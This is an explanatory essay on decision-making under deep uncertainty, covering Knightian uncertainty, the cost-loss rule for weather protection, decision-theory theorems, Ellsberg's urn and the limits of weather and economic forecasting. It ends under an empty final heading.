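# Planning under deep uncertainty: why exact predictions fail, why decisions still need estimates, and what changes at the scale of civilisation

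## What is deep uncertainty, and how does it differ from ordinary risk?

People face deep uncertainty when they must make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant part of the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Policy analysts apply the term to climate change, large infrastructure projects, financial crises and new technologies. Under ordinary risk, by contrast, people know what could happen and how probable each outcome is. The standard mathematics of decision-making uses those probabilities, so a planner who lacks them needs a substitute or a different method.

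Three choices show how uncertainty can increase. A gambler who bets on a fair die knows the six possible results and the chance of each. A student choosing a career can look up salaries and talk to people in the trade, but she cannot know how well she will take to the work or how demand for it will change over thirty years. A government writing rules for a technology that has never existed has no earlier cases to look up. Its advisers may disagree about what the technology would do, and its citizens about what they would want from it. Deep uncertainty also arises in private life. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the choice of a profession, a spouse or a place to live as examples.

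A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely something is. For repeatable events, such as rolling a six with a die, it matches the share of cases in which the event occurs in the long run. People also give probabilities to one-time events, such as a particular election result, to express a degree of belief.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and pays £9 if the die shows a six, and nothing otherwise. The buyer ends up £8 ahead with probability 1/6 and £1 behind with probability 5/6, so the expected value of the bet is

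(1/6 × £8) + (5/6 × −£1) = £0.50.

Someone who buys thousands of tickets will come out ahead by about 50 pence per ticket, though no single throw yields that amount. This is the simplest reason for taking bets of this kind. The student choosing a career can't rely on this averaging, because she will have only one working life.

A point forecast names a single value or date, such as the student earning £60,000 in 2050. A probability distribution spreads probability over all the values she considers possible, such as a 20% chance of less than £40,000, a 60% chance of between £40,000 and £90,000, and a 20% chance of more than £90,000. A scenario is a coherent account of one way things might go, such as a future in which software does the routine half of the job and firms hire fewer beginners. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, stress that a scenario does not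 forecast what will happen. It has no probability unless somebody assigns one.

### Knight, Keynes and the textbook classes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A mathematician can calculate the chance that a perfect die will land on six without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a building fire this way, but can measure it by counting fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is nearly unique and he has no group of similar cases to count. He can only estimate his chances and judge how good that estimate is. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure.

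Knight wanted to explain profit. A champagne producer who loses a steady share of his bottles to bursting can treat the loss as a fixed cost and add it to the price. Fire insurance does the same for many owners at once. Nobody can pool the manufacturer's gamble in this way, and Knight attributed the entrepreneur's income to this kind of uncertainty.

Knight treated the difference between counting cases and estimating as one of degree. Insurers never have perfectly similar buildings, and hardly any business decision is so unusual that nothing resembles it. He also granted that a person facing one isolated decision will act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. Such a person expresses an opinion as a probability and treats it like any other. People facing Knightian uncertainty therefore do use numbers, but without a count of cases or a calculation to support them.

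In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. War came in 1939, but we can't tell from that one outcome what probability a careful observer should have given it in 1937. Keynes observed that people have to act regardless, so they behave as if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. He accused classical economics of building a theory on the same pretence.

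The best-known classification in decision theory, the formal study of choice, comes from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, which divides decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes the definitions. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful". Many decisions fit none of these descriptions. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella, for example, does not know the probability of rain but would reject both 1% and 99% as absurd.

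The meaning of "uncertainty" has also broadened since then. Marchau and colleagues use the word for any lack of knowledge and treat risk as its mildest form, so more severe cases need an adjective such as "deep".

### Levels of uncertainty

Walker and colleagues replaced the textbook's single class of uncertainty with a scale. They had in mind analysts who advised governments using models, often computer models, and tended to report only the errors that statistics can describe. Complete knowledge, which nobody attains, is at the top of the scale, with four levels below it.

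**Statistical uncertainty** is uncertainty that probabilities can describe adequately. Measurement error is a simple example. Repeated weighings of the same object scatter around some value, and the amount of scatter shows how far to trust any one weighing. The probabilities are reliable only if the model behind them is sound and the data resemble the cases being estimated. Walker and colleagues quote the example of a statistician who, in 2000, could compile a precise distribution of that year's newborn weights in Washington, D.C., and still be quite unsure of the distribution for 2020.

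**Scenario uncertainty** arises when analysts can list possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how likely each one is. For example, they can describe high and low greenhouse gas emissions over a century, but actual emissions will depend on future policies, prices and inventions. Marchau and colleagues report a dispute over whether analysts should assign probabilities to such scenarios. Many researchers hold that the science cannot support reliable figures. Others reply that if experts don't give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own.

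**Recognised ignorance** is a deeper level of uncertainty, in which people know that they do not understand the basic relationships and have little scientific basis even for writing scenarios. The government with the unbuilt technology faces it if its advisers cannot say which parts of the economy the technology would affect or how. Research sometimes removes this ignorance, but Walker and colleagues warn that it can also increase uncertainty by uncovering complications that nobody had suspected.

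**Total ignorance** is the state in which people do not know that they do not know. Examples can be identified only in hindsight. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told a congressional committee that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. He had not suspected the flaw before the crisis. In the testimony, which Marchau and colleagues quote, he said he was shocked because he had seen forty years of evidence that the model worked exceptionally well.

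The level of uncertainty limits which kinds of plan make sense. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with a borrowed comparison. In it, Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years in advance, while Lewis and Clark crossed the unexplored American West expecting forks in the route but not knowing where or when they would meet them.

### The planners' definition

A field of research called decision-making under deep uncertainty grew up largely around RAND, a nonprofit research institute in California, and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Its standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, and a current web page, RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, gives it almost unchanged. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the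 following:

- the models that describe how the main forces at work affect one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models
- the value of the possible outcomes.

An error in a model's structure is different from an error in one of its inputs. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most studies of its future traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices. Marchau and colleagues note that twenty years later the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than the studies had predicted. Better data on the variables in such a model would not have fixed it, because the model left out these sources of competition.

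The definition of deep uncertainty also includes disagreement about values, which goes beyond anything in Knight or Keynes. Two officials may accept the same model of a river and the same probabilities of flood, yet rank the options differently because one cares more about the wetlands and the other about the cost. More measurement won't settle their disagreement. This can fairly be called conflict rather than uncertainty, but planners include it for a practical reason. The people with a stake in a long-lived policy change over time, as do their preferences, and nobody knows today whose standards the public will use to judge it in forty years.

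Writers differ on where deep uncertainty begins. Marchau and colleagues give a later version of the scale, with everyday examples. Choosing a supermarket queue relies on rough probabilities, while keeping an umbrella in the car prepares for rain without estimating how likely it is. They reserve "deep uncertainty" for the far end, where people face very many plausible futures or know only that they do not know. A choice among three or four scenarios without probabilities does not qualify under their usage, but it does meet the three-part definition, which is broader and more widely useful.

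### Imprecise probabilities and unawareness

Imprecise probabilities are sets or ranges of probabilities, used when the evidence does not single out one number. Knight imagined a person who is allowed to look into an urn of red and black balls but not to count them. Suppose that after looking, she is sure only that between 50% and 80% of the balls are red, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she draws a red one. If the ticket costs £6, the expected value of the bet is somewhere between −£1 and +£2, so her evidence does not settle whether to buy it. If it costs £4, the expected value is between +£1 and +£4, so she can decide to buy it without narrowing the range.

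*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) surveys several theories that represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest giving cases that call for such a set their own level on Walker and colleagues' scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty.

People can give a range of probabilities only for possibilities they have thought of. Unawareness means that the decision-maker has not thought of some possible event, option or outcome that matters to the choice. Knight had already allowed for something similar when he wrote of occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgment.

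Being unaware of a possibility is worse than lacking a probability for it, as the layout of a standard decision problem shows. Helgeson explains that decision theory starts from a table whose rows are the available actions and whose columns are the ways the world might turn out, with a consequence in each cell. Let the student's rows be law and nursing, and her columns rising and falling demand for each profession. Without probabilities for the columns, she can still check whether one career comes out ahead in every column, or compare the worst cell in each row. Now suppose she has left out a column in which software takes over most of the work of one profession. Her comparisons cover only the columns she listed, so the career that looks safest may be the one that fares worst in the column she omitted. Precise probabilities would not help, because the probabilities of the listed columns already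 add up to 1, which in effect gives the unlisted possibility a probability of zero, and she cannot tell from the table that anything is missing. A missing row causes a different problem, because she may never compare the best available action with the others.

She could add a column headed "something else" and give it a probability of, say, 10%. That would be more honest, but she wouldn't know what consequences to write in its cells. Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem this is for the theory. Mogensen and Thorstad cite an argument by Richard Bradley that the rules for keeping beliefs consistent at any one moment need only trivial changes to allow for unawareness. Even if Bradley is right, making her existing beliefs consistent would not reveal the possibilities she hasn't thought of.

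Lempert and colleagues conclude that a policy designed around a best guess may fail when surprises come, and they developed a method called Robust Decision Making in response. Over very long periods, uncertainty may amount to cluelessness, which means having no basis for saying which of two acts has the better total consequences. Yet the student will end up in some career, and a government that postpones its rules has chosen to have none for now, so both still need some basis for deciding, even if nobody can trust the numbers.

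## Can anyone decide without making a prediction?

There is a short argument that even someone who distrusts every forecast cannot decide without one. Suppose a grower can cover her seedlings in case of a night frost. If she refuses to think about the weather and goes to bed, the seedlings spend the night uncovered, just as they would if she had studied the forecast and judged the covers unnecessary. Doing nothing is therefore one of her options, and whether it is better than laying the covers depends on how likely frost is. Whatever she does makes sense only on some estimate of that chance, even if she never puts it into words. A government that declines to prepare for advanced AI because the forecasts are unreliable is in the same position.

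The argument is about what would have to be true for the grower's choice to be a good one, whether or not she has a number in her head. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, separates what makes a choice good from how a person reaches it. A person can choose as the theory recommends without calculating anything, and people who are bad at such calculations might do better with simple rules of thumb.

### The cost-loss rule

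Meteorologists have a formula for the grower's problem, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss if bad weather strikes an unprotected field, and p the probability of bad weather. If the grower lays the covers, she pays C whatever happens. If she does not, she loses L with probability p, so her expected cost is pL. Protection is cheaper on average when

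C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

*Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) gives the full rule as Thompson and Brier stated it in 1955. A decision-maker should protect if p is above C/L, should not protect if p is below it, and can do either if the two are equal, which makes C/L the break-even probability.

Suppose the covers cost £50 to hire and a frost would destroy £500 worth of seedlings. The break-even probability is 50/500, or 10%. If the grower leaves the field uncovered, her expected loss is £75 at a 15% chance of frost, £200 at 40%, and £450 at 90%. All of these exceed £50, so three forecasters who gave those different probabilities would all advise her to hire the covers. She should leave the field uncovered only if the chance of frost is below 10%. At 5%, her expected loss is £25.

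The rule assumes that the covers work perfectly and that the grower cares only about her average cost. The second assumption is reasonable if she faces the same choice on many nights.

Other choices between two options also have a break-even probability, as long as the result depends on a single event. Let a be the advantage of acting if the event happens, and b the advantage of not acting if it doesn't. Acting is better on average when pa > (1 − p)b, or p > b/(a + b). For the grower, a is £450 and b is £50, which gives 10% again. Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. She values the year at 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and values staying at home at 100 in either case. So a is 100 and b is 80, and the break-even probability is 80/180, or about 44%. Thoma supposes a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy, which makes going slightly better, but a slightly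 lower estimate would reverse the decision.

### When a better forecast is worth having

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value". A forecast gains value by influencing what people do, and the cost-loss rule shows how much it gains.

Suppose the grower thinks the chance of frost is 40%, so she would pay £50 for covers. A forecasting service would lower her estimate to 15% on two nights out of three and raise it to 90% on the third. She would know more, but both figures are above the 10% threshold for hiring covers, so she would hire them every night anyway and the service is worth nothing to her. Another service would move her estimate to 5% or 75%, equally often. Because 5% is below the threshold, she would leave the field bare on those nights, at an expected cost of £25. On the 75% nights she would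 still pay £50. Her average cost would fall to £37.50, which makes this service worth £12.50 a night.

A perfect forecast would let her pay for covers only on nights with frost. How much that would save depends on her starting estimate.

| Starting estimate of frost | Best act without a forecast | Expected cost without a forecast | Expected cost with a perfect forecast | Value of the perfect forecast |
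|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Leave bare | £5 | £0.50 | £4.50 |
| 10% | Either | £50 | £5 | £45 |
| 40% | Cover | £50 | £20 | £30 |
| 90% | Cover | £50 | £45 | £5 |

The perfect forecast is worth most at the break-even point, where she has no reason to prefer either act, and least where she is already nearly sure. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives a similar result for imperfect forecasts. Their value, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, peaks for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the long-run frequency of the event. Carter adds that nobody needs a forecast if protection is free, because people can always protect, or if it costs as much as the loss, because they gain nothing by protecting.

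Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, over Europe in the summer of 2014. One was a single detailed forecast, which gives a yes or a no. The other was an ensemble, a set of model runs that gives a probability equal to the share of runs with heavy rain. For users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios, the single forecast had no value, and they would have done better to rely on the usual frequency of rain. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users. With a probability instead of a yes or a no, each user can apply their own threshold.

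### Warnings and false alarms

Unlike the grower, who acts on her own estimate, a forecaster who warns other people must also consider whether they will listen. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. They price the villagers' response at $60, for six people losing an hour's work at $10 each, and the damage from a wolf at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms.

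Roulston and Smith then introduce a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. Issuing a warning reduces the expected cost by q(pL − C). If q is fixed, this saving is positive exactly when p is above C/L, so the threshold does not change. But people may respond more readily to a forecaster who raises fewer false alarms. In the simplest version of the model, the compliance rate equals the warning threshold t, so a forecaster who warns only above 60% gets 60% compliance, and all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common. If protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the average saving is then proportional to

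t(1 − t²).

Raising t makes more people respond but leaves more of the dangerous days without a warning. The saving is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%.

That is close to the 60% threshold that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high under the ordinary rule. Roulston and Smith offer imperfect compliance as a possible justification, but their further results give it only weak support. When their model reflected how rare high forecast probabilities are for severe weather, a 60% threshold was best only for users who were very intolerant of false alarms, and raising the threshold cut those users' average costs by less than 5%. The savings were largest, at over 50%, when confident forecasts were common, protection cost 1% of the loss and users were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. They also say that researchers have a poor understanding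 of how false alarms affect compliance in practice.

The break-even probability for protecting the sheep is still 10%. The best threshold for issuing warnings can be higher because the warning policy also affects how many people respond. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues only yes-or-no warnings is implicitly guessing the public's costs and patience, while one who publishes probabilities doesn't have to.

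### What the theorems prove

Several mathematical results support the stronger claim that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if she held definite probabilities. Each result depends on conditions that matter most when uncertainty is deep.

The **Dutch book theorem** is that if a person's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. He will pay £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and £6 for one that pays £10 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells him both tickets collects £12 and pays out £10 whatever the weather. A converse theorem is that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to either side.

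This is a case for having consistent beliefs only if we assume that the man would accept either side of any bet at a price that matches his belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out several objections: he can refuse to bet, he may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit him, and the same prices would give him a sure gain if he took the other side of the bets. So he may never lose money, even though the theorem shows that his beliefs conflict.

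For his 1954 representation theorem, the American statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who ranks acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. His axioms require that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences don't run in a circle. When two acts give the same outcome in some state, she must ignore that state in choosing between them (the sure-thing principle). Further axioms require, for instance, that the size of a prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. If she meets all the conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of how much she values each outcome (her utility), such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

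The first of these requirements is hard to meet under deep uncertainty, because someone with no clear view of what is likely may be unable to rank two acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that she must also rank some acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. A 2018 result by Gaifman and Liu, cited in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, reduces this problem by requiring only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

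**Wald's complete class theorem** assumes nothing about beliefs. The statistician Abraham Wald compared decision rules by their average loss in each state of the world. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*.

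Suppose, for example, that the grower could also buy thin covers for £40, but a frost would still destroy £260 worth of the seedlings beneath them. They would cost her £40 on a mild night and £300 on a frosty one. No probability of frost makes this the cheapest of the three options, so by Wald's theorem some other rule must beat it. Using the full covers on 70% of nights, chosen at random, does so. It costs an average of £35 on mild nights and £185 on frosty ones, less than the thin covers in both cases.

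*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes the theorem geometrically. On a graph of each rule's loss in one state against its loss in the other, the admissible rules lie along the lower edge of the plotted shape, and the slope of a line touching that edge gives the probabilities. In the grower's case, covering the field instead of leaving it bare lowers her loss by £450 on frosty nights and raises it by £50 on mild ones. The slope of the line joining those two choices corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 against frost, her 10% threshold.

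With infinitely many states, the theorem needs two more conditions, compactness and continuity. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that without them some admissible rules are not best for any probabilities. Compactness excludes problems like one Duanmu and Roy describe, in which a person picks a number above 0 and up to 1 and loses that amount. Whatever she picks, half that number would have lost her less, so she has no undominated choice.

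None of these theorems requires a person's probabilities to be accurate. A grower who gives frost a 1% chance on every night in January can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still lose her seedlings to frost each winter. Wald's theorem likewise guarantees only that a rule is best under some set of probabilities, which may be one that nobody would believe.

### What a choice reveals

A neighbour who sees the covers on the field can infer, at most, that the grower put the chance of frost above 10%. He cannot tell whether her estimate was 15% or 90%. Even this inference depends on her attitude to risk, as house insurance shows.

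Suppose a woman pays £300 a year to insure a house that would cost £200,000 to replace. By the cost-loss rule, her break-even probability of a fire is 0.15% a year. She thinks the real chance is 0.1%, which makes her expected loss only £200, but she is still right to buy the policy. Her total wealth is £250,000 including the house, and an uninsured fire would leave her with £50,000. If every halving of her wealth would hurt her equally, her break-even probability is only about 0.075%, which is below her own estimate of the risk. Someone who applied the simple rule to her purchase would wrongly conclude that she thinks the chance of a fire is at least 0.15%. Carter describes the same effect in businesses that depend on the weather. An operator with little capital, who could not survive a run of losses, will take protective action more often than the long-run rule recommends. Savage's theorem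 can separate beliefs from values only because it assumes that a person ranks a huge range of acts, far more than anyone reveals by buying a policy.

Some choices don't require a probability, because one option is better in every case. If the covers cost £600, the grower would leave her £500 worth of seedlings uncovered whatever the forecast. Savage gave the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. If he would buy it whichever candidate wins, he doesn't need to predict the result.

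This reasoning fails if the choice affects which case comes about. For example, revising tonight changes a pupil's chance of passing tomorrow's exam, so he can't justify not revising on the grounds that he would enjoy the evening more whether he passes or fails. The reasoning also covers only the cases that people have thought of, and it requires predicting what each option would lead to in each case. The businessman must still expect the property to be worth its price under either president.

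Some decision rules don't use probabilities even when no option is best in every case. One such rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Under that rule, the grower would hire covers at £50 a night every night of the year, which lowers her average cost only if frost comes on more than 10% of nights.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people do not choose as if they held a single probability even when the choice is simple and they have time to think. The standard example comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person who draws one ball at random is offered two choices between bets, with these payoffs:

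| Choice | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| First | On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Second | On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Second | On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer to bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. In each case they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. No single probability of black fits both preferences. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that black is more likely than red, so its probability must be above 1/3. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, a yellow ball pays the same on both bets, so the person should ignore that outcome, and without it the two choices are identical.

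Ellsberg tried his bets on leading theorists of the day. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms, but Savage himself broke them and stood by his preferences. Ellsberg argued that when careful people understand an axiom and still choose not to follow it, the axiom may be at fault. He considered the minority who preferred the unknown chances no less reasonable.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to defend the axioms. Suppose a person plans to bet on red if the coin lands heads, and on black or yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, she has a 50% chance of winning. If she instead plans to bet on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails, her chance is again 50% for every colour. Someone with the usual preferences prefers the first plan's bet whichever way the coin lands, yet both plans offer the same chances. Ellsberg replied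 that adding the coin changes the original choices. Raiffa's argument does challenge the usual preferences for anyone who can toss a coin before betting, but it doesn't help her decide what probability to assign to black.

Researchers also disagree about how strong ambiguity aversion is. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran an experiment to find the point at which people were indifferent between bets with known and unknown chances. They found aversion to the unknown chances only as a secondary effect.

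Even people who show the usual pattern use estimates. They know that the chance of red is 1/3 and that the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. According to Ellsberg, many of them act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Suppose someone's best estimate for black is 1/3, and her rule is to give half the weight to her best estimate and half to the worst case in the range, which for black is 0. She then values the bet on black as if its chance were 1/6, so she prefers red. By the same rule, she values the bet on red or yellow as if its chance were 1/2, so she prefers the bet on black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3.

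### How exact an estimate must be

A range is often enough for the grower too, if all of it lies on one side of her 10% threshold. If the range runs from 5% to 40%, she has reason to look for more information or to decide based on her attitude to risk.

Small errors near the threshold also cost little. If the true chance of frost is 12% and she leaves the field uncovered because she thought it was 8%, her expected cost is £60 instead of £50. If the true chance is 90%, leaving the field uncovered costs her £400 more on average than using the covers. Most decisions of this kind need an estimate, but a rough one is usually enough to avoid the expensive mistakes.

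Some decisions need a more precise estimate. Each additional half metre of a sea wall has its own break-even probability, so a range that settles whether to build the wall may not settle how high to make it. Decisions about rare disasters are harder. If a £50 precaution would prevent a loss of £5 million, the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. For an event that has never happened, experience may not show whether the chance is 1 in 10,000, which would justify the precaution, or 1 in a million, which would not.

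## Why do exact predictions break so easily?

Choosing the height of a sea wall may require a more exact forecast than anyone can make. A small error in the starting data or in a growth rate can grow into a large error in the forecast. A detailed forecast comes true only if its many parts are all correct. The system may change after the forecaster has studied it, and people may react to the forecast itself. These five problems affect forecasts in different ways, and most of them still leave a planner with some useful information.

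### Small errors that grow

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz once restarted a computer weather simulation with 0.506 instead of 0.506127 and got entirely different results, as Plus' *Butterfly flap felt across world* recounts. Nothing in the simulation was random. Lorenz's *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) showed that this sensitivity to small differences in starting values is normal in systems whose behaviour stays within bounds but never settles into a repeating cycle.

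If errors double every two days, a temperature error of 0.1°C reaches 3.2°C after ten days. Instruments ten times as accurate would delay this by the time an error takes to grow tenfold, which is

2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days.

Another tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy would extend the forecast by another 6.6 days. Each extra week is therefore very hard to gain, but a forecaster with good enough instruments could still predict as far ahead as she liked.

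Lorenz's later work cast doubt even on that. The 1963 equations leave out how flows of different sizes affect one another, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains. In 1969 he considered fluids with motion at many scales, in which errors in small features double faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Suppose that errors take four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to large ones, two days to reach the medium-sized systems from the next size down, one day for the step below that, and so on. An error in even the tiniest feature then reaches the largest systems within

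4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 days,

and no improvement in instruments can push the forecast past that point. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, meteorologists widely accept this theory but are less happy with the two-dimensional equation that Lorenz based it on.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. The researchers reran a leading European model with starting errors cut to a tenth of their present size and gained at most 5 more days. One of these runs, looking 15 days ahead, predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe, which had a severe cold spell, and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures stayed near or above normal.

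Machine-learning models trained on about 40 years of past weather now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, but they have not extended the range of useful forecasts much. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the standard version of one such model, Pangu-Weather, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Small errors grow in these models, but without the very fast early growth that Lorenz described in 1969. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models also lack this fast early growth.

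Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the accuracy and the gap to the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the weather. The models learn the average effect of those features but not the errors that spread from them. When the team ran a version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time instead of 24, its errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

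Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the traditional limit of about two weeks on useful weather forecasts. For dates throughout 2020, they searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, another machine-learning model, its best forecasts. With these, its forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33. But the search relied on knowing the weather that followed, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions cut errors at four days by 62% for GraphCast but only 21% for Pangu-Weather, which suggests that they partly corrected for GraphCast's own faults.

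Sensitive dependence ruins predictions of the exact sequence of events, such as the day a storm arrives, but does much less harm to predictions of averages and ranges. Vonich and Hakim cite a finding that forecasts based on many model runs keep some skill for about 23 days. Anyone in London can predict years ahead that July will be warmer than January.

### Growth that compounds

An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7 times as large after a century (1.02¹⁰⁰), while one that grows by 3% is about 19 times as large. Two forecasters who use these rates will differ by only 10% on the economy's size in ten years, but by a factor of 2.7 on its size in a hundred. They will also disagree about when it becomes ten times as large, which takes 116 years at 2% and 78 years at 3%.

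In forecasts of economic growth, a mistake about the starting point does little harm. A forecaster who overestimates today's economy by 5% but gets the growth rate right will still be 5% too high in a century. Errors in the growth rate matter most when they persist. If her yearly growth figures are off by about one percentage point, randomly too high or too low, most of the errors cancel out and she will typically miss the economy's size in a century by about 10%. If she assumes 3% growth every year and the true rate is 2%, her estimate will be 165% too high.

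Compounding therefore makes predictions of distant sizes and dates unreliable, but the predicted direction still holds. Both forecasters expect a much richer society, and if growth stays between 2% and 3%, they can rule out the economy only doubling or growing a hundredfold.

### Detailed stories

Suppose an official predicts that a new railway will open in 2040, and her prediction depends on ten assumptions about funding, planning permission, tunnelling and so on. Each is 90% likely, and they are independent, so the failure of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all ten hold is

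0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

If the assumptions are not independent, the chance that they all hold could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if they always fail together, for example because a single budget crisis would make them all fail. It is 0% if exactly one of them fails in every case. The official therefore needs to know how the assumptions are connected, as well as how likely each one is.

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an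 invasion was only one of the ways relations could break off. The invasion supplies a reason for the break and makes it easier to imagine. People seem to judge a story by its coherence, which usually improves with detail, when they should consider how many ways it could fail.

Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's assumptions can also make it look too unlikely. The railway might open in 2040 even if one assumption fails, because the builders could find other money or choose another route. If there are three independent ways for it to open, each with a 35% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73%. So "the railway will open by 2045" may be a good forecast even when each detailed account of how it will happen is probably wrong.

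### A system that no longer exists

Past data help with prediction only if the process that produced them is still operating. In 1972 and 1973, rises in American farm prices surprised even the best-informed people in government and business. Exchange rates had begun to float and international markets were expanding rapidly, so earlier prices were a poor guide.

Collecting more data may not make predictions accurate when conditions change. For example, a river floods a road once in 50 years, which suggests a 2% chance of a flood each year. Then builders pave the land upstream, and the true chance rises to 10%. Five years later, an engineer who averages the whole record should expect to find about 1.5 floods in 55 years, or 2.7% a year, because most of the record predates the paving. If she uses only the last five years, the record is so short that there is a 59% chance she will find no floods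 at all.

A policy based on past data can change the behaviour that the data recorded. A government might learn from past records how much wheat farmers plant after a year of high prices, and use this relationship to set a guaranteed price. Once farmers know about the guarantee, they have less reason to look at last year's price, so the old relationship no longer predicts how much they will plant. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

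Unlike compounding alone, structural change can reverse a trend. But some constraints survive it. Water will still run off the paved land into the same valley, so an engineer who models the flow can estimate the new risk before the next flood. Weather forecasting is similar. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of machine-learning models and cite a 2026 comparison in which physics-based models predicted record-breaking extremes better. They also note that machine-learning models can learn from similar events in other regions, so data from elsewhere sometimes make up for a lack of local precedent.

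### Forecasts that change the outcome

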